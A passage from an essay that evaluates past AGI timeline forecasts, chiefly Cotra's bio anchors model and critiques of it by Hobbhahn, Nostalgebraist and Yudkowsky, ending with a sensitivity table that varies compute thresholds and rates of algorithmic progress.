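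The errors in the growth rates don't depend on when AGI arrives, so the record already supports the part of Alexander's explanation that concerns the inputs. But it doesn't show that correcting algorithmic progress gives the right date, because no one has measured the threshold for AGI. A threshold 10,000 times lower would have moved the simplified model's forecast from 2047 to 2035, almost as far as correcting algorithmic progress did.

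When Cotra revised her forecast in 2022, she moved her median to 2040, mainly because she had lowered the bar. She had been picturing AI that could do nearly all scientific work, and now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough. She also thought short training tasks might suffice. She expected more investment and automation to speed up research, but she didn't list a higher measured rate of algorithmic progress among her reasons, so she had evidently missed the model's most important error. A commenter pointed out that the OpenAI study she had relied on also found faster gains for some language and game-playing systems.

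#### Fixed values

Hobbhahn (2022) argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that Cotra's bio anchors model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the price of compute and algorithmic progress instead of distributions that change over time. He also thought algorithmic efficiency was doubling faster than the model assumed, every 1.3 to 1.6 years. He cut the weight on the evolution and genome anchors from 10% each to 3% and 1%, and assumed that an AI model would need about a third of the brain's computing speed, whereas Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's speed.

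His best guess for the inputs gave a median of 2036, and a more aggressive set gave 2032. His personal median was 2041, to allow for wars, regulation and other things the model ignored. By December 2023 he had moved to 2030 or earlier. He had also withdrawn his one argument for later dates, that chips were improving more slowly than Cotra assumed, because it ignored the lower-precision arithmetic that AI chips use.

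His point about fixed values is compatible with Alexander's explanation. Cotra picked a poor value for algorithmic progress and also left her uncertainty about it out of the model. Using a wider range wouldn't have given her the right value, but it would have put more probability on early dates.

#### Moore's law

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model added little to the assumption that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, would continue. If the trend continues for long enough, even a rerun of evolution becomes affordable, so the model is guaranteed to produce some date for AGI. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions like this, and that working out the date is still useful.

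The simplified model suggests Nostalgebraist was right that Cotra's version depended on Moore's law. If the price of compute had stopped falling in 2020, the date would have moved from 2047 to 2073. With algorithms improving 3x a year, the same change moves it only from 2033 to 2036. So the dependence came largely from Cotra's low estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Nostalgebraist also complained in passing that Cotra based this estimate on one paper about image classifiers.

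Chip prices kept falling, so the record can't show what would have happened if they hadn't. But most of the growth in compute for the largest training runs came from higher spending rather than cheaper chips.

#### A flawed method

Yudkowsky's objection, that the brain's computation is no guide to what AI needs, is the hardest to test. He also expected AGI well before 2050, because either existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or somebody would find better ones. Alexander considers this reasoning basically correct, since the first seems to be happening. That is fair, but "before 2050" is much easier to get right than a median with a distribution around it, and it is also still unconfirmed.

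Even the arrival of AGI might not settle whether the anchors were accurate, because people would first have to agree on how to measure algorithmic progress. Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2030, and the largest training run has grown 4x a year from 10^27 FLOP in 2026. If algorithms improved 3x a year from 2020 to 2030, matching that run with 2020 methods would take about 10^34 FLOP, almost exactly Cotra's combined median. If they improved 6x a year, it would take about 10^37, which is closer to her long-horizon anchor.

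Forecasters can score predictions about intermediate steps before human-level AI arrives. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* does this for a scenario published in April 2025 and uses the results to estimate that the scenario's takeoff to superintelligence would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Such scoring helps catch errors early, but it is weak evidence of whose arrival date to trust, because in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks.

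### A check to run before publishing

Cotra discussed which parameters mattered most and gave readers a tool for changing them, but her headline distribution used only one growth rate for each input. A forecaster can avoid this limitation by varying the least certain growth rate and the threshold together.

This table applies the check to the simplified model. A forecaster in 2020 could have justified each of the three rates. The first is Cotra's, the second is the unadjusted result from image recognition, and the third allows for language models improving faster than image classifiers.

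| Threshold, with 2020 methods | Algorithms improve 1.3x a year | 1.68x a year | 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 2035 | 2032 | 2028 |
| 10^33 FLOP | 2040 | 2036 | 2030 |
| 10^35 FLOP | 2047 | 2040 | 2033 |
| 10^37 FLOP | 2055 | 2044 | 2036 |
| 10^39 FLOP | 2063 | 2050 | 2038 |

If the five thresholds are equally likely and algorithms improve 1.3x a year, the median date for human-level AI is 2047, and no threshold is reached by 2033. If the three rates of algorithmic progress are also equally likely, the median is 2038, and 4 of the 15 combinations of threshold and rate give a date by 2033. Equal weights are crude, and choosing 3x as the top rate is easier in hindsight. Still, a forecaster who saw this table in 2020 would have known that a week spent studying algorithmic progress would be more useful than a week spent on the evolution anchor.

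The same check should include slow cases. With Cotra's other inputs and a threshold of 10^35 FLOP, the superforecasters' path for spending gives 2059 instead of 2047. A forecaster also has to decide which inputs would be wrong together. Cotra's smaller errors were mostly in the same direction as the large one. This is to be expected, because when AI does well, companies spend more on chips and hire more researchers, so spending and algorithmic progress both speed up. If the forecaster drew each input independently, very early and very late dates would look less likely than they are.
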